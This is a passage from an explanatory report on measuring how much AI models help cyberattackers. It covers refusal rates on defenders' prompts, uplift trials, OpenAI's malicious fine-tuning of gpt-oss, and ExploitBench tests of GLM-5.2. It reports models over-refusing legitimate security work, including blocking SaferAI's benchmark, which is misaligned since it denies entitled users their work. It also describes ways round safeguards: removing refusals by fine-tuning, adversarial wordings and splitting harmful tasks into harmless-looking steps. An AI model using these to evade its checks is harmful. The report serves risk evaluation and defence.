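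The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest. But the words alone don't explain the refusals, which Campbell and colleagues could predict much better from a numerical summary of a prompt's overall meaning than from a list of sensitive words. The models seem to have refused prompts because they broadly resembled harmful requests, and defenders can hardly avoid writing prompts that do.

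Models refused 21.8 percent of prompts that said the work was authorised and 11.6 percent of those that didn't. The statement itself caused at least part of the difference, because the rate fell to 13.7 percent when the researchers removed it from the same prompts. Students may also have been more likely to mention authorisation when a task looked suspicious. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to refuse more often when a prompt claims authorisation, because attackers often make that claim falsely.

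Attackers will lie to a model that believes what users say about themselves, but honest defenders can't explain their work to a model that ignores those claims. Campbell and colleagues want models to infer a user's purpose from a longer stretch of conversation and to consider verifiable authorisation. Researchers at the security company Irregular have proposed ignoring the stated purpose and judging what the request would accomplish.

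### Judging requests by their technical content

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them and delete the recent activity logs. All three models refused when the request had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the requested actions were identical.

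Under their proposal, experts ignore the introduction and rate the request on five properties:

| Property | What the experts estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how serious the resulting harm would be |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the reply would supply |
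| Defensive benefit | How much the reply could improve someone's security |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request |

The experts found that the cloud-storage request would carry out core steps of a theft, and they rated its risk as moderate, its complexity as fairly low and its defensive benefit as limited. They also thought honest users would rarely make it. A developer then turns the ratings into a rule. Under the strictest example in the paper, the model complies only when the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate, so it would refuse the cloud-storage request however the user introduced it. More permissive rules use all five properties.

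This approach can distinguish requests that a catalogue of attack methods groups together. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for a way to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. MITRE's catalogue puts both in the same category, but the Windows request is common and needs little expertise, while the Cisco request is rarer, needs an expert and involves a device on which intrusions are harder to detect. A developer could reasonably allow the first and refuse the second.

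Applying the same rule to everyone puts defenders at a disadvantage, because a tester who has a company's permission to attack its systems gets the same answer as a criminal. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges that a highly restrictive policy would probably block many legitimate defensive requests. As a partial remedy, Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified professionals more access. The decision would then depend again on the user's identity, but the developer would have checked it.

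The ratings also depend on judgement. Experts disagreed, for example, about how much experience one data-extraction task required, and they tended to rely on their own careers to estimate how common a request was. Linder and colleagues recommend combining several people's ratings. A deployed model would need an automatic classifier to assign the ratings, and that classifier could make errors like those of the benchmark judges. The paper illustrates possible policies but doesn't measure how many attackers they would stop or how many defenders they would turn away.

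Rating each request separately also misses an attacker who splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps. Linder and colleagues therefore recommend adding controls that assess a user's requests together. Neither these controls nor checks on users' credentials carry over to downloaded weights.

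## The RAND trial: how much AI helped people carry out attacks

Measuring uplift requires watching people attempt attacks with and without a model. AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND, an American research nonprofit, which ran it from September 2025 to January 2026 and published the results in May 2026.

### How the trial worked

AISI wanted to know how much AI helped attackers below expert level, because there was little evidence on this. Aguirre and colleagues recruited 157 people, from novices to technical participants, some with a cybersecurity background. About half, chosen at random, could use AI tools. The rest worked without AI as a control group.

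Random assignment should have roughly balanced skill and patience between the groups. It also prevented improvement from practice from being mistaken for help from the AI, which could have happened in Meta's Llama 3 trial.

The AI group used leading models of the time, all closed: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours to work, according to Sperisen and colleagues, the RAND team that later reused the challenges.

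The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. This let RAND measure whether people finished, how far they got and how long they took.

### What the participants achieved

Aguirre and colleagues found that the gains from AI on whole attacks were generally too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, novices gained more from AI than technical participants did. Among people who finished a challenge, novices also had the larger gain in speed.

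| | Novices | Technical participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

The results on the harder chains are of little use for measuring partial help, because someone who got most of the way with a chatbot's advice counted as a failure, just like someone who gave up at the start. They do suggest that a 2025 chatbot couldn't get an amateur through a difficult attack in a working day.

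Novices got the most help with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going, rather than improving their work equally at every stage. Outside the trial, a beginner who would have quit after an hour might carry on with this kind of help. The researchers advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. They also want future studies to focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

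The speed gains were also statistically insignificant, and they are harder to interpret than the completion rates. They were measured only among people who completed a challenge, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. If AI helped some weaker participants complete a challenge, those people were probably slow, and the average would understate how much time AI saved everyone else. A few unusually quick finishers in the AI group could instead make the average overstate the savings.

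Refusals also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40 percent of those people (about 16, or one in five of the AI group) needed three or more follow-up messages. It was reasonable for RAND to leave the refusals in, because an attacker using a closed model would run into them too. But the trial didn't measure how much more the same models would have helped without refusal training, which is the case that matters for open weights. Measuring that would have required another group using versions that don't refuse.

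### Why an 18-point gain can be statistically insignificant

A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would have less than a 5 percent probability of producing one at least that large. With small groups, even a big difference can fail this test.

The counts in this example are invented, but they produce the reported gap of 18 percentage points. If RAND's participants had divided evenly between the two skill levels, about 39 novices would have had AI and 39 would not. If 20 of those with AI and 13 of those without had completed the easiest chain, the completion rates would have been 51 percent and 33 percent.

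If AI made no difference, the same 33 people would have succeeded whichever group they were in. An even split would put 16 or 17 of them in each group. If three or four more than that ended up in the AI group by chance, the result would be an 18-point gain. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, roughly one time in six.

A confidence interval shows the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For a difference between two success rates, the usual approximation starts with the standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary from one trial to the next:

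standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with and without AI, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With the invented counts:

standard error = √[(0.513 × 0.487)/39 + (0.333 × 0.667)/39] ≈ 0.11

95% interval = 0.18 ± 1.96 × 0.11 ≈ −0.04 to 0.40

So the true effect could be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. Because the interval includes zero, the result is insignificant. The width depends on the number of people and on how common success is, as three invented trials with the same 18-point gap show:

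| Completed with AI | Completed without AI | 95% interval for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 of 39 | 13 of 39 | −4 to 40 points |
| 12 of 39 | 5 of 39 | 0 to 36 points |
| 60 of 117 | 39 of 117 | 5 to 30 points |

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. If AI truly raised novices' success rate from 33 to 51 percent, a trial with 39 people in each group would find a significant result about 37 percent of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, which would take about 115 novices in each group. Detecting a 5-percentage-point gain, like the one among technical participants, would take more than 1,500 people in each group if about half of them succeeded.

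For release decisions, it matters that "no significant uplift" doesn't mean "no uplift". On the invented figures, the data fit a gain of 40 points about as well as a small loss. To show that a model was harmless, a developer would have to set a limit on tolerable uplift beforehand, then get an interval entirely below it. With a limit of 10 points and a third of the control group succeeding, this would take more than 170 people in each group, even if both groups did equally well.

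The comparison between skill levels is even weaker. Novices gained 13 points more than technical participants, but that figure combines the uncertainty of two estimates. If the technical groups also had 39 participants each and their results varied as much, the interval would extend about 30 points on either side of 13. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe their evidence of higher uplift among novices as limited.

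Few uplift trials are much larger. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies in fields from biology to law. The median study had 110 participants, compared with 62 in Meta's trial.

### Script Kiddie Uplift: counting steps

A trial can provide more information about each person by measuring how far they progress. Che, Poveda and colleagues did this in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. A script kiddie is a low-skilled, opportunistic attacker. The researchers designed eight attack tasks that such a person might realistically try, covering five of the attacker goals in MITRE's catalogue. They broke each task into steps that look harmless on their own, and experts checked that the steps were feasible.

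They first gave the steps to ten models from four model families. The models rarely refused, although they identified the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most produced functionally complete code, and the code from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini was the closest to ready for use. A model can therefore often refuse openly malicious requests and still supply most of the parts of an attack.

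The team then had 38 novices make 101 attempts at the tasks, either with code from the models or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, a statistically significant difference (95 percent interval 0.16 to 1.71). They also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis of the same study was less conclusive. For each task, Che and colleagues estimated the probability that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 0.5 means no difference. The combined estimate was 0.59, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.72. They attribute the statistically insignificant result to having only eight tasks. Those tasks are also a small sample of what attackers do, so the average gain might differ with another eight.

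This trial's results are compatible with RAND's. Che and colleagues counted steps in tasks they had designed for novices, whereas RAND's headline result is based on complete attacks, two of which were too hard for almost everyone. RAND also found that AI helped novices get started. Both results are consistent with 2025 chatbots helping beginners make some progress, but usually not enough to finish anything difficult.

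### Which attackers gain the most

Che and colleagues also looked at people who had completed tasks in both settings. With the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. Luck may explain some of this, because people who do badly once tend to do better the next time. If the researchers ranked participants by their results without the code, the weakest would have improved somewhat anyway.

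Still, the direction matches RAND's finding, and Meta's volunteers showed the same pattern. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition on the training platform Hack The Box, produced a much larger set of results. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports on 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight. About 73 percent of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46 percent of the human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5 percent. The best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

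The 27-point gap in solving at least one challenge is unlikely to be due to chance, because with this many teams the formula above gives an interval of roughly 18 to 36 points. But the competition didn't assign AI to teams at random, and teams that had built and entered an agent may have been more skilled or more committed than the average human team. Adding more teams would narrow the interval without removing this bias. RAND's trial made a fair comparison but had too few people.

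The ratio also shrinks partly because the number of challenges is limited. A team that solves 5 of 36 challenges unaided could do several times better, but one that solves 25 can improve by at most 1.44 times. An easy test can therefore hide gains among experts. Among the top teams in NeuroGrid, the AI advantage appeared mainly in speed, and the best AI teams finished challenges several times faster than the best human teams.

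Skill at using AI matters as well as skill at hacking. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 participants in a 24-hour university competition an AI assistant and studied their 2,299 messages to it. Some people who knew little about such competitions but had used AI a lot for security problems scored competitively, while some with intermediate security knowledge but little AI experience solved few challenges. Novices tended to write vague requests and repeat them in the hope of a better answer, whereas experts supplied more technical detail.

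The study had no control group, so it doesn't measure uplift, but it does suggest that "novice" is too broad a category for a trial. A beginner who has spent a year working with coding assistants may get much more from a model than one who hasn't, and an average over both would hide the difference. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees similarly expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, and possibly much more for the same person six months later.

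### What trials in biology add

Researchers have run more uplift trials in biology than in hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. The whole sequence was completed by 5.2 percent of those with language models (about four people) and 6.6 percent of those with only the internet (about five).

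Almost everyone failed, as in RAND's harder chains. The formula gives a rough interval of −9 to 6 points, so a large gain in completion is unlikely. But even a 6-point gain would nearly double the number of novices who succeed, which for a rare and serious crime could matter more than it appears to in points. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier uplift studies, lists a modest benefit on intermediate steps for this trial, which is also similar to RAND's result.

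The gains were far larger on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Nearly 90 percent reported little trouble with the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices apparently failed to get, or to use, the best answers available.

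The two trials used different tasks and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable. The results plausibly differ because laboratory work requires manual skill, which a chatbot can describe but not perform. Hacking requires much less manual skill, since an intruder does almost everything by typing commands, and a model with access to a command line can type them itself.

### The same challenges with an agent

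RAND's participants had to turn a chatbot's advice into actions. Sperisen and colleagues removed that step by giving the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They reported in June 2026 that it had solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only minimally, to deal with stuck processes.

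This includes the chains that almost none of the human participants had completed in eight hours. But in at least one case, a model used progress another model had already made on the target, so not every run started with an untouched target.

The retest changed both the models and the way of using them, so it can't show how much each contributed. Tang and colleagues' competition suggests that the way of using them matters a lot. They ran autonomous agents on the same challenges as the human teams, and the strongest would have come second overall, at a cost of $96.32. Participants' prompts had often limited the human teams, but the agents didn't depend on them. The models in RAND's trial might also have achieved more as agents. If so, the trial understated what an attacker could already do with AI in 2025.

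Sperisen and colleagues didn't recruit novices to operate the agent, so they have no new uplift figure. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, and that chatbots can help with the installation. If they are right, uplift on the harder chains has gone from around zero to nearly 100 points. A small trial could confirm an effect that large. If five novices with the agent all succeeded and five without it all failed, the result would be statistically significant, because chance would produce a split that complete less than 1 percent of the time.

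The targets in both RAND studies were passive, so none of these results measure success against a defended company. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect and respond to an attack. Newer models have since taken over a better-protected simulated network on their own, but AISI didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

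The 2025 trial is therefore reasonable evidence only of what amateurs could do in eight hours with that year's chatbots, which sometimes refused to help. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that people making safety decisions usually want to know how well users would perform a few years after a model's release, once they had become better at using AI. A developer that publishes weights has to forecast this before release and allow for agent software that doesn't exist yet.

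## gpt-oss: testing the model an attacker could make from it

OpenAI attempted such a forecast in August 2025, before it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It trained a copy of the larger model to maximize its hacking ability, tested the copy and kept it private. Eric Wallace, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the aim as estimating a rough "upper bound" on the harm adversaries could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

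### Why OpenAI looked past refusals

gpt-oss-120b did well on ordinary refusal tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it replied safely to every request about illicit activity in the company's standard set, and to 98 percent of requests about non-violent crime that testers had combined with a known adversarial wording. On a newer and harder set of conversations, it replied safely to 69 percent of non-violent illicit requests, slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o4-mini.

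Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. In their experiment, a copy given an extra round of training refused almost no unsafe requests and answered difficult science questions as well as before.

Refusals also didn't affect the cyber results, because even the original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, which were competition puzzles and practice networks. To judge the risk, OpenAI had to find out how much better the model could become at these tasks.

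### Building the worst case

OpenAI called its experiment "malicious fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on it.

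The researchers played this role with OpenAI's best in-house methods. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For cyber capability, the tasks were 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, mostly from high-school and university-level competitions. The model worked at a command line with standard security-testing tools and could search the web, although OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions.

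OpenAI then tested the tuned copy on professional-level puzzles that it had kept out of the training, and on five cyber ranges. A puzzle counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. One of the ranges simulated an online shop, where the model had to exploit several weaknesses and move between machines. OpenAI rated four ranges as easy and one as medium. Wallace and colleagues had no human results for comparison, but they expected that a security professional could solve all five.

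The only comparison model in the cyber tests was OpenAI's o3, one of its most capable released models at the time. OpenAI had judged o3 well below "High" cyber capability, the level at which its safety framework requires special safeguards.

### What the tuned copy could do

| Test | Original gpt-oss-120b | Tuned copy | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University-level puzzles | Second to o3 | Left out, because it had trained on them | Best |
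| Professional-level puzzles | Slightly below the tuned copy | 3 percentage points below o3 | Best |
| Five cyber ranges, without hints | None solved | None solved | None solved |

The gain from tuning on the professional puzzles was small enough to be noise. OpenAI's model card reports that no model solved a range after receiving a rough plan of attack, but Wallace and colleagues, also at OpenAI, imply that there were some successes.

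Tuning helped much more in biology, where OpenAI ran a parallel experiment. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of that gain to removing refusals and adding web browsing, neither of which mattered much for hacking. The tuned cyber model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, so a few hundred more puzzles did little to correct these problems.

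The researchers also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these additions raised the score by more than 4 percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with a formula for the share of puzzles solved within k attempts:

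share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble each other. α is 1 if the attempts are independent and lower if the model tends to repeat the same mistakes, in which case each retry adds less. For example, with p at 10 percent and α at 1, a model would solve 72 percent of puzzles within 12 attempts and would need 14 to reach 75 percent. With α at 0.5, it would solve 31 percent within 12 attempts and need about 173 to reach 75 percent.

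From gpt-oss's actual scores, they estimated that it would need 367 attempts to solve 75 percent of the professional puzzles. An intruder on a live network would probably attract attention long before that. But they acknowledged that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities, because that work happens on the attacker's own computers, where nobody else would see the failures. The attacker could run gpt-oss-120b there too, since it fits on a single high-end graphics processor.

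### The argument for release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the experiment, concluded that the tuned copy hadn't reached "High" in either biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to publish. Put in order, the reasoning has five steps:

1. The tuned copy is about as capable as anything an attacker could make from gpt-oss.
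2. It is no better at hacking than o3.
3. o3 is well below "High".
4. A model that stays below "High" after such tuning is safe enough to publish.
5. Attackers can already download models of similar ability, so the release adds little risk.

The comparison with o3 supports the argument well. A gap of 3 points is too small to prove that o3 was better, and OpenAI describes the two models' cyber results as comparable. But the models only have to be roughly equal for the argument to work, since o3 wasn't close to the threshold. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss the advantage of extra training that o3 didn't get.

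The other steps are less well supported. For the last one, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models only in biology, so it had not measured whether equally good hacking models were already available. The cyber case for release therefore depended almost entirely on o3 and the "High" threshold.

### Whether the elicitation was strong enough

Few attackers could have trained the model better than OpenAI did in 2025. The main doubts concern the practice material and the agent software, both of which Wallace and colleagues list among their limitations. The 264 practice puzzles covered cryptography well but included no real vulnerabilities that were still unknown to defenders. The agent software was basic, and other researchers had already got better results with systems that keep track of progress and divide the work among several agents.

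Calling the experiment a worst case is therefore too strong. In the model card, OpenAI says its puzzle scores are probably lower bounds, because better software or more elicitation could raise them substantially. An upper bound on harm based on these scores would have to allow for that possible increase, and OpenAI published no such allowance.

Outside reviewers raised the same issue before release. OpenAI had asked the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its methods. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. One recommendation was to let the model make several attempts in every test and select the best result. OpenAI tried a version of this in the cyber tests but declined to rerun all the tests because it expected little further gain.

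METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, marked six as urgent, and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. This supports the method, but the review was narrow. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days and didn't ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It removed a reference to differences between the draft and final papers at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions didn't change.

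METR also points out that OpenAI excluded attackers with more resources than it had assumed. A company might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the result, which an attacker could then start from. The assumed budget isn't extreme, either. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour, so an attacker with several million dollars could pay for as much computing as the original training run used. The imagined attacker fell short of OpenAI mainly in expertise, which a government's hackers might match.

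### "High" as a release criterion

OpenAI's framework defines "High" as capability that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to automate their work and so run many more operations. They took a model's failure in the ranges as strong evidence that it lacked skills needed to automate that work.

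That was reasonable evidence in 2025, because a model that can't complete an easy practice network in 30 trials is unlikely to run attacks on real companies by itself. But when every model scores zero, a test can't show how far each is from success. RAND's harder attack chains had the same weakness.

One of METR's urgent requests was for clear criteria for rating a model "High", and METR considers it only partly met. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, considering test results, likely attackers, available safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model.

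OpenAI's approach has some merit, because a fixed score can become meaningless if a benchmark turns out to be flawed or too easy. The lack of a fixed score matters less when a model is as far from the threshold as gpt-oss appeared to be. But if a model were near the threshold, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had applied its standard or adjusted it to permit a release.

A rating below "High" also doesn't rule out help with many ordinary crimes. A model might help a beginner extort money from a small business without raising the risk of catastrophe. Wallace and colleagues didn't give gpt-oss to people attempting attacks, so they didn't measure uplift. OpenAI recognised that it couldn't intervene after release, so it gave more weight than usual to what gpt-oss would add to existing technology.

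### The rising baseline

To estimate what the release would add in biology, OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. SecureBio found that the tuned gpt-oss generally did better than it. Two more Chinese open-weight models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during testing. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the tuned gpt-oss. It concluded that gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

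The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI didn't give the rival models the same extra training or tools and so probably underestimated what attackers could already get from them. But the case for release had become stronger within weeks simply because other developers had published their models. After August 2025, the next developer could count gpt-oss among the existing models in its own comparison.

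This is the rising-baseline objection to judging a release by marginal risk. Small increases in risk add up, even if developers are right each time that withholding a model would make little difference. Wallace and colleagues raise the objection themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk, to avoid a gradual climb to "High" or beyond.

A fixed ceiling answers the objection if it stays fixed. A ceiling defined as a large improvement on attackers' current tools will rise as those tools improve. The developer also has to be willing to withhold a model that exceeds the ceiling even if rivals have already published similar ones, a choice OpenAI didn't face with gpt-oss.

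One outside reviewer suggested another way to measure the added risk, which was to score an open model and a strong closed model in combination. An attacker might use the closed model for most of the work and turn to the open one only when the closed model refuses. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test tasks, so the result would have shown little about real attacks. That is a fair reason not to run the calculation on those tests, but it also means the tests couldn't measure one of the main ways an open model might help an attacker.

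### Later tools and later models

The weights of gpt-oss haven't changed since 2025, but the software people can use with them has. Better agent software can partly correct faults like the model's poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Such software had already greatly raised scores on Meta's exploit puzzles. OpenAI could retest gpt-oss as new tools appear, but it could do little about a bad result beyond warning people.

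Newer models have probably lowered the risk from gpt-oss more than better software has raised it. Researchers told CBS News in 2026 that China's embrace of open-weight models was narrowing its capability gap with the United States. An attacker who can download a stronger model has little reason to spend months improving an old one. This supports OpenAI's judgement about gpt-oss in particular, although it also shows the baseline rising.

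Closed models have advanced much further. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber and rated it "Critical", the level above "High". The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was already rated "High". In 2025 all of OpenAI's leading closed models were below "High", so OpenAI could infer that a weaker open model was too. Now that leading closed models have reached that threshold, a developer has to measure an open model against it directly.

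Parts of OpenAI's method also appear in the risk framework that Z.AI co-wrote and in Meta's tests of its closed model Muse Spark 1.1. OpenAI later released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss that sorts content according to a written policy, and reported baseline safety evaluations comparing it with the original gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would adopt the full worst-case test. They also warned that even small open models might eventually reach "High", and that safe releases would then require new methods, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks.

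## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: government tests of open models in 2026

On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Z.ai had co-written the framework that recommends judging an open-weight model by the most an outsider could get out of it, but it reported no results from cyber or safeguard benchmarks for GLM-5.2. Government institutes ran such tests once the model was public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. CAISI, which had evaluated models from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, in 2025, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

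### Malicious questions and technical tasks

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with attacks, including planning, exploits, sabotage and ways around common defences. Much of this work also has honest uses, so each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI sent each request separately, and other language models graded GLM-5.2's single answer. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known adversarial wordings and used the most effective one, but GLM-5.2 still complied with few requests, and its answers tended to become less detailed.

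CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark of real flaws in the Chrome browser. The model worked as an agent, running commands and reading the results for up to 300 turns. CAISI recorded how many turns each model completed before the model or a filter around it stopped the work, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

The two results are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses requests mainly because they state a harmful purpose, rather than because they involve attack work. The harmful purpose was explicit in the 30 questions, whereas the exploit tasks resembled assignments for a security researcher, who may need to show that a known flaw is dangerous. CAISI similarly concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when a request isn't overtly malicious. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had found the same weakness in older chatbots.

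Ten tasks are a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 6 percent of the time. But a refusal rate that low would hardly stop an attacker, who could try again.

The exploit tasks are more relevant to misuse than the questions, because attackers don't have to tell a model that they are committing a crime. A malicious-code benchmark made up of the 30 questions would have made GLM-5.2 look well protected, but even that result applies only to the unaltered model.

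### ExploitBench: how far a model gets with a known flaw

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code websites send to the browser. Each model receives a vulnerable copy of V8, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can with V8's usual defences on. Attackers can do the same with any published patch and use the result against people who haven't updated their browsers. Google offers $10,000 for the first full exploit of each of these flaws.

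Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as a success. A crash is a long way from control of someone's computer, so Lee and Brumley divided the work into 16 achievements, called capability flags, in five stages:

| Stage | Flags |
| --- | --- |
| Reaching the faulty code | 2 |
| Triggering the flaw | 3 |
| Gaining limited control inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attack | 4 |
| Gaining access to memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
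| Taking control of the program and running the attacker's own code | 2 |

A program awards the flags by checking what an exploit does. For the later stages, it uses secret values that change from run to run, so a model can't earn a flag by claiming success or repeating an old answer. Grading by program avoids the errors language models make when they judge malicious-code benchmarks.

Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per flaw and counted the best result. Their tests came before GLM-5.2 but included its predecessor, GLM-5.1. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each point:

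| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

The public models could usually find the faulty code, which isn't hard when they have the patch, but they didn't come close to a full exploit. Many of them stalled with turns left. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic hadn't released to the public, got through the sandbox on about half of the flaws. It cost an average of $204 per attempt, compared with $6.49 for GLM-5.1.

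CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in its own software and reported the percentage of all available flags that each model earned:

| Model | ExploitBench score |
| --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 |

These percentages are easy to misread because a model can score points without producing a usable exploit. If all 16 flags applied to every flaw, a model that triggered each flaw and got no further would earn 5 of the 16, or 31 percent. On the same assumption, GLM-5.2's 21.4 percent would be an average of 3.4 flags per flaw. Running the attacker's own code matters most in practice, but it is only one of the 16 flags.

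For these capability scores, CAISI used versions of the three closed models without their system-level safeguards, such as the filters that normally screen requests. It left every model's refusal training in place. Members of the public using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for the same work might therefore be blocked. GLM-5.2 has no such filters when people run it themselves, so it could be more useful to an attacker than a closed model with a higher score.

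According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. CAISI had run GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers, and warned that tests of Z.ai's own service, where the company can add protections, might give different results.

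The refusals by Opus 4.7 also had a drawback, since they blocked the work of SaferAI, a legitimate user. But Anthropic could relax the safeguards for approved testers, as it evidently did with Opus 4.8 for CAISI.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as published, without the extra training for hacking that OpenAI had given gpt-oss. The scores therefore show roughly what someone could do with the published weights, but not how much a skilled team could improve the model.

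### How AISI measured a lag of four to seven months

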